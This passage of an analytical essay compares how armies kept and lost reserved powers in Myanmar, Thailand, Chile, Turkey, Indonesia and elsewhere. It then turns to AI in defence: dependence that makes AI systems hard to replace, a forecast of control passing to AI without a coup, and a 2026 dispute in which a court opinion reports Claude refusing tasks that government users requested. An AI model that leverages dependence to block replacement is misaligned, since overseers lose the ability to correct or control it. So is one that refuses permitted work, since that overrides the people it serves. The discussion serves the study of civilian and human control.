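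Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD) won the 2015 election and governed for five years under these rules. In 2020 it proposed reducing the army's seats in stages, and the soldiers in parliament voted the plan down. That November the NLD won 396 of the 476 seats that voters filled, against 33 for the army's ally, the Union Solidarity and Development Party. The army alleged fraud, and the election commission rejected the allegation. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi and the president, and the commander-in-chief, General Min Aung Hlaing, took power.

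This coup is the hardest to explain as a commitment problem. No elected majority, however large, could lawfully take away the army's seats or ministries, so officers had little reason to fear a broken promise about them, and something else must explain why they seized power.

Myanmar's army may have seized power partly because its vetoes covered less than it wanted to keep. It could block constitutional amendments, but it could not stop the government from working around the constitution. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons were foreign citizens, so in 2016 her party used an ordinary majority to create a new post for her, state counsellor, from which she led the government. In 2018 her government moved the department that runs local administration from the army-controlled home ministry to a civilian one.

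The election also closed the army's path to the presidency. The two houses, with 664 seats in total, elected the president. The army's 166 appointed members needed only 167 of the 498 elected members to reach a majority, so an allied party could have put a general in office with just over a third of the elected seats. The USDP had won about 7 percent of them. In *Bounded Democratization*, Self (2022) attributes the outcome to the army's lack of a strong party it trusted and treats the coup as a response to the NLD's three humiliating defeats of the USDP. Ali, in *The Enemy Gets a Vote*, similarly links recent coups in Asia and the Sahel to disputed elections and constitutional reform.

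Min Aung Hlaing was also close to mandatory retirement. He was born on 3 July 1956, according to Xinhua's *Profile* (2026), and commanders had to retire at 65, so he would have lost his post five months after the coup. This explains the timing well, but not why so many other officers obeyed, since most of them would gain nothing from his staying on. Fear of five more years under the NLD better explains their behaviour, though nobody outside the high command knows how it weighed these considerations.

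The army probably also misjudged the consequences. Reuters' *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing criticises ASEAN, sets out government agenda* (2026) puts the number killed in the resulting civil war at about 100,000, with millions displaced. The army organised an election at the turn of 2026, which the USDP won. Min Aung Hlaing took office as president on 10 April, five years after voters had blocked his electoral route to the presidency.

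Min Aung Hlaing presides over only part of Myanmar. Fighting prevented voting in constituencies across 102 townships, and he promised to hold elections there in 2027, according to ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026). He also said that conscription would continue. DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026) reports that he joined the USDP in September. In November, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations still refused to invite him to its summit, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026). The coup brought him the presidency, but it also caused the army to lose territory and foreign acceptance that it had held under the NLD.

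### Thailand, 2006 and 2014

Thailand's army has twice used a coup to change the rules under which civilians govern. In September 2006 it overthrew Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra, who had promoted relatives and former classmates to senior commands and looked likely to win another election. The 2007 constitution replaced a fully elected senate with one in which 74 of the 150 members were appointed. A tribunal dissolved Thaksin's party and banned him and its other leaders from politics for five years. A separate law gave the commanders control over promoting generals.

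Voters elected Thaksin's allies again in 2007 and his sister Yingluck in 2011. She was careful to leave the army's affairs alone, but the army chief, General Prayut Chan-o-cha, seized power from what remained of her government in May 2014, after months of street protests and a court ruling that removed her from office.

The next constitution, in 2017, went further. The junta selected a 250-member senate, including the heads of the armed services and the police, and for five years these senators voted with the 500 members of the lower house to choose the prime minister. A candidate backed by the whole senate needed only 126 votes from the lower house, about a quarter of its members. Prayut won the vote for prime minister in 2019. The Thai generals had guarded against the kind of electoral defeat that shut Myanmar's army out of the presidency.

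The commitment problem explains Thailand's 2006 coup fairly well, because Thaksin was already interfering in army promotions. It explains the 2014 coup poorly, since Yingluck had respected the army's domains. Pawakapan argues for another motive: defending the monarchy had become central to the army's mission and its claim to legitimacy, and the army acted with allies in a royalist network. An army with that motive, like Brazil's generals, is hard to satisfy with concessions.

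In *Coups and Constitutional Change*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) put the chance of a new constitution after a successful coup at 42 percent and found that most of these constitutions resemble those of other autocracies.

### Evidence across countries

Cross-national research has not settled how much formal reserved domains affect the risk of a later coup. The closest figures come from Grewal, who used the share of the budget that the previous dictator spent on the army in 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010. Where that share was above 30 percent, the new democracy had a 40 percent chance of falling to a coup within ten years. Where the army had been weakest, the chance was below 10 percent.

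The same research found that dictators with strong armies had about a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing power to a coup. A 40 percent chance over ten years is about 5 percent a year, ten times as high. The samples differ, so the ratio is rough, but its direction is what we would expect from the commitment problem.

However, an army's budget share is a poor measure of its veto powers, because a rich army may be more dangerous simply for being stronger, whatever its legal rights. Weak armies also carry risks. Grewal found that new democracies that inherited them were about three times as likely to see an elected leader dismantle democracy, and about three times as likely to fall into civil war.

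Self used 525 regime transitions from four datasets to score, from 0 to 1, how tightly armies limited elections and institutions as they left power. Armies tended to impose tighter limits where the party they had ruled with was weak. In the main dataset, this result was statistically significant after controlling for other factors, but a similar result for the party's level of organisation was not. Self explains why armies write such rules but does not establish which of them later fail.

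It is hard to test whether reserved domains cause coups. If armies demand the most protection where they trust civilians least, mistrust could produce both strong reserved domains and coups. Coups might then follow strong domains even if the domains did nothing to cause them.

Aydogan's dissertation studies the question most directly, by examining how an index of military privileges relates to coups. The index combines army-owned businesses, the reach of military courts, the ceremonial standing of commanders and whether an officer is defence minister or head of the government. Including heads of government blurs the question a little, because a country led by a general may already be under military rule. Gutmann and Voigt (2013), in *The Role of the Constitution in Constraining the Military*, looked for constitutional rules that make coups less likely. They found that economic conditions,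 political instability and the type and age of the regime reliably predicted coup attempts, but they could establish no effect for many other factors.

### The coups that did not happen

This section covers Pakistan, Egypt, Myanmar and Thailand because their armies took power, so these cases cannot show how often a threatened army seizes power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments challenge their armies and 10 of them fall to coups, while another 100 avoid any challenge and 2 fall. Someone who studied only the 12 coups would see that 10 followed a challenge and might conclude that challenging an army almost always brings a coup, even though 90 of the 100 governments that did so survived.

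Many elected governments have survived alongside armies with reserved domains. Chile's army twice put troops on alert but left Aylwin in office, and Turkey's government defied a military warning in 2007 and won the election that followed. Among the democracies in Grewal's study, even those with the most favoured armies had an estimated 60 percent chance of lasting ten years without falling to a coup. Myanmar's army accepted the NLD's election victory in 2015, though it overturned the party's 2020 victory.

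The same caution applies to the idea that armies stage coups when they have no lawful way to remove a government. It fits the coups against Sharif, Morsi and the NLD, but Pinochet also had no lawful way to remove Aylwin and did not overthrow him. He may not have needed to, because Chile's right-wing senators could block most of what the army feared.

Governments also choose when to confront their armies. Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, found that leaders take fewer steps to protect themselves against a coup when the risk of one is high, presumably because those steps can provoke it. Leaders who dismiss commanders are therefore often those who believe they can do so without provoking a coup. Sharif acted while his army chief was on a flight, and Morsi while the army was embarrassed by the deaths in Sinai. Most governments that see a greater danger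 probably never try to dismiss their commanders.

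## How civilian governments took reserved domains back

Civilian governments usually took reserved domains back in stages. Chile waited for appointed officials to leave, Portugal's parties joined together to abolish a military council, and South Korea's president dismissed a faction of officers before it could react. Turkey relied at first on the prospect of joining the European Union. Indonesia's army gave up seats and posts but kept its immunity. Civilians generally left the army's finances and the trials of soldiers until last.

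### Chile waits for the appointees to leave

The appointed senators who protected Chile's 1980 constitution had eight-year terms, which ended in March 1998. President Frei chose two of their successors. Presidents who had served six years also became senators for life, so Frei joined the Senate in 2000, and his successor, Ricardo Lagos, could expect a seat in 2006. The unelected seats had given the right its Senate majority in 1990. By the early 2000s they were starting to help the centre-left, and the right had less reason to defend them.

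The army also lost prestige in these years. British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 on a Spanish warrant, and he spent more than sixteen months in detention. In 2004 a United States Senate inquiry revealed that he had hidden millions of dollars at Riggs Bank in Washington, which embarrassed admirers who had thought him honest. That November the army commander, General Juan Emilio Cheyre, accepted that the army as an institution bore responsibility for past abuses.

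In August 2005 Congress approved a constitutional reform with votes from both the government and the right. The reform:

- abolished the appointed and lifetime seats in the Senate
- let the president dismiss a commander after informing Congress, without the National Security Council's consent
- made the council an advisory body that only the president could convene
- gave every state body, not only the armed forces, the duty to guarantee the institutional order

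Chile's civilian governments avoided a confrontation by waiting, but the wait lasted fifteen years, and Pinochet died in 2006 without being convicted. The electoral system that favoured the right remained in place until 2015.

### Portugal's parties abolish a military council

Portugal's 1976 constitution created the Council of the Revolution and barred parliament from revising the constitution until the next parliamentary term, which began in 1980. Officers and politicians therefore knew in advance when parliament could first change or abolish the council.

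Revising the constitution required the votes of two-thirds of the deputies, and no party was close to that. Bruneau counts ten governments between 1976 and 1987, and no party won a majority of the vote in that period. In 1982 the governing centre-right alliance and the opposition Socialists together formed the two-thirds majority. Bruneau thinks the wish to join the European Community was probably the main reason the revision passed. General Eanes, who had chaired the council, told him in 2015 that the council had been important in letting soldiers and parties settle their differences after the revolution.

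The revision gave the council's judicial work to a new constitutional court. Building a ministry that could run the armed forces took much longer than abolishing the council. A defence law passed in the same year as the revision redefined the forces' relationship to the government in 74 articles, but Bruneau dates firm civilian control only to the early 1990s. By then a single party held a stable majority, and the defence minister, Fernando Nogueira, had his own political following and held public meetings around the country to argue for reform. Laws passed in 1993 moved powers from the armed forces to his ministry.

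### South Korea's president removes a faction

Kim Young-sam took office in February 1993 as South Korea's first civilian president in three decades. Members of Hanahoe, a private club of army officers, had led the coup of December 1979 and still held many of the most important commands. Kim's two predecessors, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, were both members.

Eleven days after his inauguration, Kim dismissed the army chief of staff and the head of the Defence Security Command, which watched other officers for disloyalty. Chun had used that command to organise the 1979 coup. In April Kim replaced the commanders of the special forces and of the capital's garrison, the officers best placed to move troops against him.

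Surprise helped, but Kim also had potential allies inside the army. Hanahoe had reserved the best posts for its members, so other officers gained from its fall. Sharif had little such support in Pakistan's army when he tried to replace Musharraf six years later.

Kim put off dealing with the coup until later. In July 1995 prosecutors declined to charge Chun and Roh over it. After public protests, parliament passed a special law that December, and a court convicted both men in August 1996. Members of their club had lost their commands three years earlier, and no revolt followed the convictions. Kim pardoned both men in December 1997.

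### Indonesia's army trades seats for immunity

Under Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for three decades, the army claimed a "dual function" in defence and politics. Officers held unelected seats in parliament and ran ministries and provinces. After protests forced Suharto out in May 1998, the army gave up these positions in stages. Its seats in the lower house fell from 75 to 38 in 1999 and to none in 2004. A 2004 law barred serving officers from business and from all but ten civilian institutions, most of them concerned with security.

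The army kept its territorial commands, which station soldiers alongside local government across the country and had long been its main source of political influence and unofficial income. It also kept its immunity. In August 2000 an assembly in which officers still sat added a ban on retroactive prosecution to the constitution. A special court tried soldiers and police officers over the 1999 violence in East Timor, but judges eventually acquitted all of them. This may have been a tacit bargain, or the army may simply have defended what it valued most.

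Mietzner, who spent a decade researching the Indonesian army, puts more weight on quarrels among civilians. He argues that rivalry between the main Muslim groups from 1998 to 2004 let the army protect its interests and stay in politics. In July 2001, for example, President Abdurrahman Wahid declared a state of emergency to stop the national assembly removing him. The army refused to enforce it, and the assembly replaced him with his vice-president. Mietzner finds that the army's political role shrank after 2004, when civilian politics became more stable.

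### Turkey and the European Union, 1999 to 2005

The European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate in December 1999 and made civilian control of the army a condition of membership. In *Prime Movers, Specific Features and Challenges of Security Sector Reform*, Cizre describes the prospect of membership as the main driving force behind Turkey's reforms.

In October 2001 Turkey's parliament amended the constitution to add deputy prime ministers and the justice minister to the National Security Council, which gave civilians a majority. The cabinet had been required to give priority to the council's recommendations, but now it only had to evaluate them. A general still ran the council's secretariat, which kept its powers over the ministries.

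The next government took on the secretariat. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and other former Islamists had founded, won about a third of the vote in November 2002. Most other parties fell below the ten percent threshold, so the AKP received almost two-thirds of the seats. A law that took effect in August 2003:

- ended the secretariat's executive powers and its right to demand documents
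- let a civilian lead it, on the prime minister's proposal
- cut its departments from eleven to seven and the council's budget by 60 percent
- reduced the council's regular meetings from one a month to one every two months

In October 2003 Turkey's National Security Council skipped its monthly meeting for the first time in 41 years. A January 2004 regulation abolished the secretariat's department for psychological operations, and later that year a diplomat became the first civilian to head the secretariat. These changes probably weakened the army more than the new civilian majority on the council did, because the council had exercised its power between meetings through the secretariat.

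The army kept much of its power. The chief of the general staff still answered to the prime minister, not the defence minister, and the law giving the army a duty to protect the republic was unchanged. The government delayed the secret National Security Policy Document because it did not want political Islam listed as an internal threat. Civilians played a larger part than before in writing the document, which was ready in October 2005, but Cizre found its content much the same.

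Cizre argued that the accession process gave the government some protection against the army's reaction to its reforms. She warned that the government was losing this protection as its own enthusiasm for membership faded.

### The failed memorandum of April 2007

The army tested the government in 2007, when parliament had to elect a new president. The AKP nominated its foreign minister, Abdullah Gül, whose wife wore a headscarf. Secular Turks held large demonstrations against the choice. Late on 27 April, after the first round of voting, the general staff posted a statement on its website. The generals called the armed forces a party to the debate and defenders of secularism, and said the forces would show their attitude when necessary.

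In 1997 Erbakan's coalition had broken up under similar pressure. This time the government's spokesman replied the next day that the chief of the general staff answered to the prime minister. The Constitutional Court then annulled the presidential vote because fewer than two-thirds of the deputies had attended, although no such quorum had been applied to earlier presidential elections. The government called an early general election.

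On 22 July the AKP won 46.6 percent of the vote, up from 34.3 percent in 2002, but fewer seats than before because a third party had passed the threshold. That party attended the next presidential vote, which ended the dispute over attendance, and parliament elected Gül in August. The army's threat had plainly failed to frighten voters away from the AKP, though rapid economic growth also contributed to the result.

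The main difference from 1997 was that the government did not depend on a coalition partner. But the army's allies in the courts still had power. In July 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close the AKP, one fewer than the law required.

### Coup-plot trials and the 2010 referendum

The government's supporters then used the courts against the army. In the Ergenekon investigation, which began in 2007, prosecutors alleged that a secret network of officers, journalists and academics planned to overthrow the government. A second case, Sledgehammer, began after a newspaper published documents in January 2010 that seemed to show that officers had planned a coup in 2003. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 serving and retired officers in that case.

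Much of the Sledgehammer evidence was forged. The plans were on discs that supposedly dated from 2003, but some files used the Calibri typeface, which Microsoft introduced with Office 2007. Others referred to companies and hospitals by names they adopted only later. The economist Dani Rodrik and his wife Pınar Doğan, whose father was the main defendant, publicised many of these errors. In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, and a retrial ended in acquittals in March 2015. The Ergenekon convictions were also overturned.

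Many of the police officers and prosecutors behind the cases belonged to the preacher Fethullah Gülen's movement, then an ally of the AKP. The government supported the trials until it fell out with the movement in 2013, and Erdoğan later said he had been misled.

The trials still broke up the high command. In July 2011 the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force left their posts together in protest at the arrests. Such a resignation would once have alarmed a government, but Erdoğan appointed successors.

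Constitutional reform continued alongside the trials. On 12 September 2010, the thirtieth anniversary of the last full coup, 58 percent of voters approved a package of amendments. The amendments let civilian courts try soldiers for crimes against the constitutional order, stopped military courts from trying civilians in peacetime and removed the immunity of the 1980 coup leaders. They also enlarged the Constitutional Court and the body that appoints judges and prosecutors. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package, and critics warned that the judicial changes would let the government and its allies fill the courts.

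Civilian leaders soon removed other legal supports for military tutelage. In 2010 the government cancelled the 1997 protocol on military intervention in public disorder. In 2013 parliament rewrote Article 35 of the Internal Service Law, the basis of earlier interventions, to limit the army's duty to defence against foreign threats.

### The coup attempt of July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of officers sent tanks into the streets, bombed parliament and took the chief of the general staff prisoner. Erdoğan, by then president, appeared on television by video call and asked people to resist. Crowds confronted the soldiers, most of the army did not join, and the attempt failed by morning. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement.

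Some of the accused officers had risen into posts left vacant by the earlier trials. Those trials had weakened one group of officers without making the army loyal to elected governments. The coup attempt shows that an army can lose its reserved domains and still contain people willing to stage a coup, although the plotters had much less chance of success without the high command's support.

The government used its victory to finish the legal changes. It put the army, navy and air force under the defence ministry and the gendarmerie under the interior ministry. It also replaced the military academies with a university that the defence ministry controls. Constitutional amendments in 2017 abolished military courts except in wartime.

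But the same amendments replaced the prime minister with a much more powerful presidency. During a two-year state of emergency, the government closed many newspapers and broadcasters and dismissed about 125,000 public employees by decree, far more than the state had punished after the army's 1997 campaign. In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival, days before his party chose him as its presidential candidate.

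Turkey ended military tutelage without becoming more democratic. The reforms gave elected leaders the powers that officers lost, and by then those leaders faced few other checks. In South Korea, the legislature and the courts could still check an elected president. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, its members voted within hours to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

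### Why money and immunity came last

The no-coup condition suggests why the order of steps matters. In the earlier example, a coup was worth 28 to the army. Suppose its reserved domains are worth 50, with 20 coming from control over promotions and a security council and 30 from its own income and immunity, and that officers expect no further losses. If the government takes the income and immunity first, the army is left with 20, so a coup becomes worthwhile. If it takes promotions and the council first, the army keeps 30 and does not stage a coup.

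The government can then promote officers who would refuse to join a coup. If that lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.45, the expected value of a coup falls to 1, and the government can safely take most of the rest. These numbers are invented. Officers who foresaw the later losses would resist the first step, but officers may miss the danger when each step is small, as Turkey's high command perhaps did in 2001.

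Dates from three countries roughly fit this order:

| Country | Political veto | Trials of soldiers | The army's own income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Ended in 2005 | Military courts lost cases against civilians in 2010 and cases with civilian victims in 2016 | Congress abolished the copper levy's military funding in 2019 |
| Turkey | Weakened from 2001 to 2004 and defied in 2007 | Civilian courts gained powers in 2010; military courts ended in 2017 | The OYAK pension fund kept its companies |
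| Indonesia | Seats in parliament ended in 2004 | The Constitutional Court ordered a change in October 2026 | The 2004 law ordered the state to take over army businesses within five years, but it did so only in part |

Chile is a partial exception, since its judges began to narrow the 1978 amnesty in the 1990s, long before Congress changed the constitution.

Argentina tried the opposite order. Its army had lost the Falklands War in 1982 and could not stop the trial of the junta leaders in 1985. When courts turned to lower-ranking officers, some units revolted, and Congress exempted most of those officers from prosecution. Trials can send hundreds of officers to prison, whereas a seat on a council matters mainly to a few generals. Kyle and Reiter's *Militarized Justice in New Democracies* describes how officers threatened another revolt if a civilian court tried Aldo Rico, who had led the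 first one in 1987. The army later reinstated him so that a military court could try him instead. Trials of officers resumed on a large scale only after 2003.

Kyle and Reiter compared attempts to reform military courts in thirteen Latin American countries. They counted a reform as successful if it moved human rights cases to civilian courts and the army consistently complied. All three countries that bargained with the army succeeded:

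- **Colombia:** the army gained money, soldiers and American aid
- **Argentina:** the army received more money for equipment
- **Nicaragua:** the army secured its survival as a professional force

Of the ten countries that acted without the army's agreement, only Panama succeeded, and it had abolished its army after an American invasion.

Bolivia's failure was typical. In May 2004 its Constitutional Court ordered the army to let civilian courts try soldiers for human rights abuses. The army confined its troops to barracks and threatened the court with "grave consequences", and the government gave way.

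The sample is small, and armies may bargain only over things they can do without. Argentina is also a debatable example of a bargain, because its army was probably too weak by 2008 to refuse. Kyle and Reiter concede that even after a successful bargain, a government that must reward its army for obeying the law does not fully control it. Colombia's army gave up jurisdiction over cases of torture and forced disappearance while its role in internal security grew.

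### Indonesia widens the army's role again

Indonesia's settlement of 2004 lasted two decades. In March 2025 parliament changed the armed forces law to let serving officers work in 14 civilian institutions instead of 10. JURIST's *Indonesia expands military role in civilian affairs amid protests* (2025) lists the attorney general's office and the counterterrorism agency among the additions. The law also raised the retirement age for generals from 58 to 60 and widened the army's duties outside war. bne IntelliNews' *Indonesia's military reforms leave millions on edge* describes an earlier proposal to let soldiers go into business again, which parliament did not revive.

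The army did not need to threaten anyone to get the bill passed. The Independent's *Why Indonesia's new military law is alarming pro-democracy activists and rights groups* reports that all eight parties in parliament backed it, and that supporters of President Prabowo Subianto, a former general, largely controlled the house. Critics told The Diplomat (2025) that the law would erode the barrier between army and government that reformers had built after Suharto. The new posts are not a reserved domain by Valenzuela's test, because elected politicians granted them freely and could take them back. They resemble the posts Bolsonaro gave to Brazil's officers, and a later president might find them hard to withdraw.

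Civic groups challenged the TNI Law in court. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected one challenge and dismissed four others (Indra, *Constitutional Court rejects 5 petitions challenging TNI Law*, 2025). A year later, another case had been pending for about eleven months (CNN Indonesia, *Koalisi Sipil Desak MK Segera Putus Uji Materiil UU TNI*, 2026).

The court was bolder about immunity. An expert witness cited in the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Experts Push for Revision of Military Justice Law* (2026) pointed out that a national assembly decree of 2000 and the 2004 law had already confined military courts to military offences. But parliament never changed the 1997 law that governs those courts, so they kept trying soldiers for ordinary crimes. In 2026 a military court tried four soldiers over an acid attack. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesian Military Court Reduces Acid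 Attack Sentences* (2026) explains that civilian police have no power to investigate soldiers.

On 15 October 2026 Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that soldiers accused of ordinary crimes must be tried in civilian courts, according to CNN Indonesia's *MK* (2026). The court gave the government and parliament up to two years to amend the 1997 military court law, as Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼宪法法院责令修订《军事法院法》* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2026) calls the ruling a major step for justice.

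Latin American experience is a reason for caution about reforms that begin with a court ruling. Kyle and Reiter found that such reforms failed in Bolivia and Peru, where parliament responded by giving military courts more power. They were also pessimistic about Mexico, but its Congress passed a reform in 2014, a year after their study. Indonesia's ruling also depends on parliament, which recently voted to give the army more power.

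### Divided officers, united civilians, foreign pressure and lost prestige

In *Crafting Civilian Control in Emerging Democracies*, a comparison of Argentina and Venezuela, Trinkunas argues that a transition to democracy gives elected officials a chance to use their greatest leverage over the army to build institutions that shift power permanently. Argentina was close to strong civilian control by 1995. Venezuela built only weak control after 1958, though it was enough for the elected government to survive two coup attempts in 1992.

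Chile and Turkey suggest that the chance to take reserved domains back can also come much later. In Chile, President Aylwin had little leverage in 1990, but President Lagos had a great deal in 2005. Civilian leverage grew as appointees left, the army's reputation fell and the right found less to gain from the old rules.

Divisions among officers best explain the outcome in South Korea, where a president could promote the rivals of the men he dismissed, but they don't explain Chile's, because its army was still fairly united when it lost its veto. Foreign pressure helped in Portugal and in Turkey before 2005. It explains less about Turkey in 2007, when the government defied the army even though hopes of joining the European Union had faded. The military's loss of prestige mattered in Argentina after the Falklands War, in Indonesia after Suharto and in Chile after the Riggs Bank scandal, but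 Turkey's army was still widely respected when its 2007 memorandum failed.

Civilian unity fits more of the cases, though it does not require every party to agree. In Turkey in 2007, a single party with a secure majority was enough, even though the main opposition party and the highest court opposed the government. Chile and Portugal needed larger majorities, and parties outside the government cast the decisive votes. The army lost its veto once it no longer had enough civilian allies to block reform or bring down the government.

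United civilians can also give an army back powers it has lost, as Indonesia's eight parties did in 2025, so being able to control the army doesn't mean they want to.

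## Policy areas most likely to become reserved to AI systems

Civilian governments took reserved domains back from armies by outvoting, retiring or dismissing particular people. A government that had handed part of its defence to AI systems might have nobody to outvote or dismiss. Every officer could accept its order to restore human control as lawful without anyone knowing how to carry it out.

### How dependence blocks a decision

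Suppose a new defence minister wants the country's air defences to hold fire more often near civilian flight paths. The AI systems that run those defences forecast that the country would lose two air bases in a war if it made the change. The forecast may be right, but the officers who could have tested it have retired, so the minister can only check it with the same systems or the company that supplies them. Switching the systems off would leave cities exposed for months while the ministry trained new crews, so the minister drops the idea.

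To outsiders, the resulting policy looks like the government's free choice. Dependence on AI systems may never produce an open quarrel like the ones that showed who held power in Chile, so it is harder to detect than a general's veto.

A simple condition shows what the minister is weighing. Let B be the value of the change to the government, S the cost of setting up a replacement system, L the loss for each month without a working system, and T the number of such months. The government goes ahead only if

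B > S + L × T

Suppose, using invented values, that replacing a system is worth 50 to the government (B), the switch costs 15 (S), and each month without a working system costs 10 (L). If the old system keeps running until the new one is ready, there is no gap (T is zero), the total cost is 15, and the government makes the change. If the old system stops at once and a replacement takes seven months, the total cost is 85 and the government abandons the change. Whoever controls the old system can therefore decide the outcome by helping with the handover or refusing to.

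### Why armies might be unable to give AI up

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI will become harder to switch off, until doing so is as impractical as switching off the power grid. In their account, firms that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do. Once AI manages a company's operations, those operations move too fast for people to manage without it, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again.

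Rivalry between states would force governments to keep relying on AI in their armed forces. An army without AI would lose to one that had it, so removing AI "would endanger a nation's security". Hendrycks and colleagues expect control to pass to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without a coup. They still recommend that armed forces adopt AI, because they think a country that does not will be too weak.

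This is a forecast, and it compares an army that has AI with one that has none. A government that wants a different policy seldom has to give up AI altogether, since replacing one system with another may be enough. The argument would rule out civilian control only if replacements were also unavailable or had the same faults as the original. A dispute in the United States in 2026 is the best test so far of how hard replacement is.

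### What armed forces use AI for in 2026

The heaviest documented use is in the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces there rely on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence program. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped them and their Israeli allies strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that its users may be unable to keep up.

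CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes a retired admiral, Mark Montgomery, who said in March that the armed forces were processing about 1,000 potential targets a day. That volume alone does not put the decisions beyond human review, since a hundred officers working twelve-hour shifts would have 72 minutes for each target. The time actually available depends on how many reviewers the ministry employs.

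On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that 123 children were killed and that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) says the site had changed but nobody had properly updated the intelligence record. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the reports are right, human approval was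 a weak safeguard because the person who gave it relied on the same outdated record as the software.

Maven also gave analysts access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn says Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

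Much of the department uses AI less intensively. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, interviewed officials who use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. One of them pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil cannot connect to an inbox or to other software. Another official refuses to see staff who have not run their work through AI at least once. The department does not yet depend deeply on AI, but some managers are getting their staff used to relying on it.

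### Seven months to replace one model

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, and for more than a year Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on them. The company's terms barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said the uses that worried Anthropic were already illegal. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said both uses would be contrary to American values.

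On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and gave it six months to hand its work to another provider. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes him as saying American forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The Pentagon accused the company of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

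On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic in its lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority opinion describes two ways a supplier can constrain a defence ministry. One is to build restrictions into the model, and Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks that government users requested. The other is through the contract. A disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

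Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The concern was about future failures, since the opinion's opening summary mentions refused tasks but no failed operation. The ruling may not be final. Morse wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably rehear the case.

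Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had planned. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove it, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could ask to keep it for critical work that had no viable alternative. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products being used in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A second memo, in April, moved the deadline to 29 September.

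Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Maven had switched months earlier. On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

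A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But the department then had to put each replacement through security reviews, and users had to learn a new set of mistakes to look for. Contractors also had trouble finding out where Claude was being used. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software firms subcontract to one another, so a customer may not know which products rely on it. Some of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue an order of less than one page.

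Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that in June the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and protects government networks, was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The government had called Anthropic a danger to national security, but it allowed an exception for a model it found hard to replace.

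### Technology that armies can still redirect

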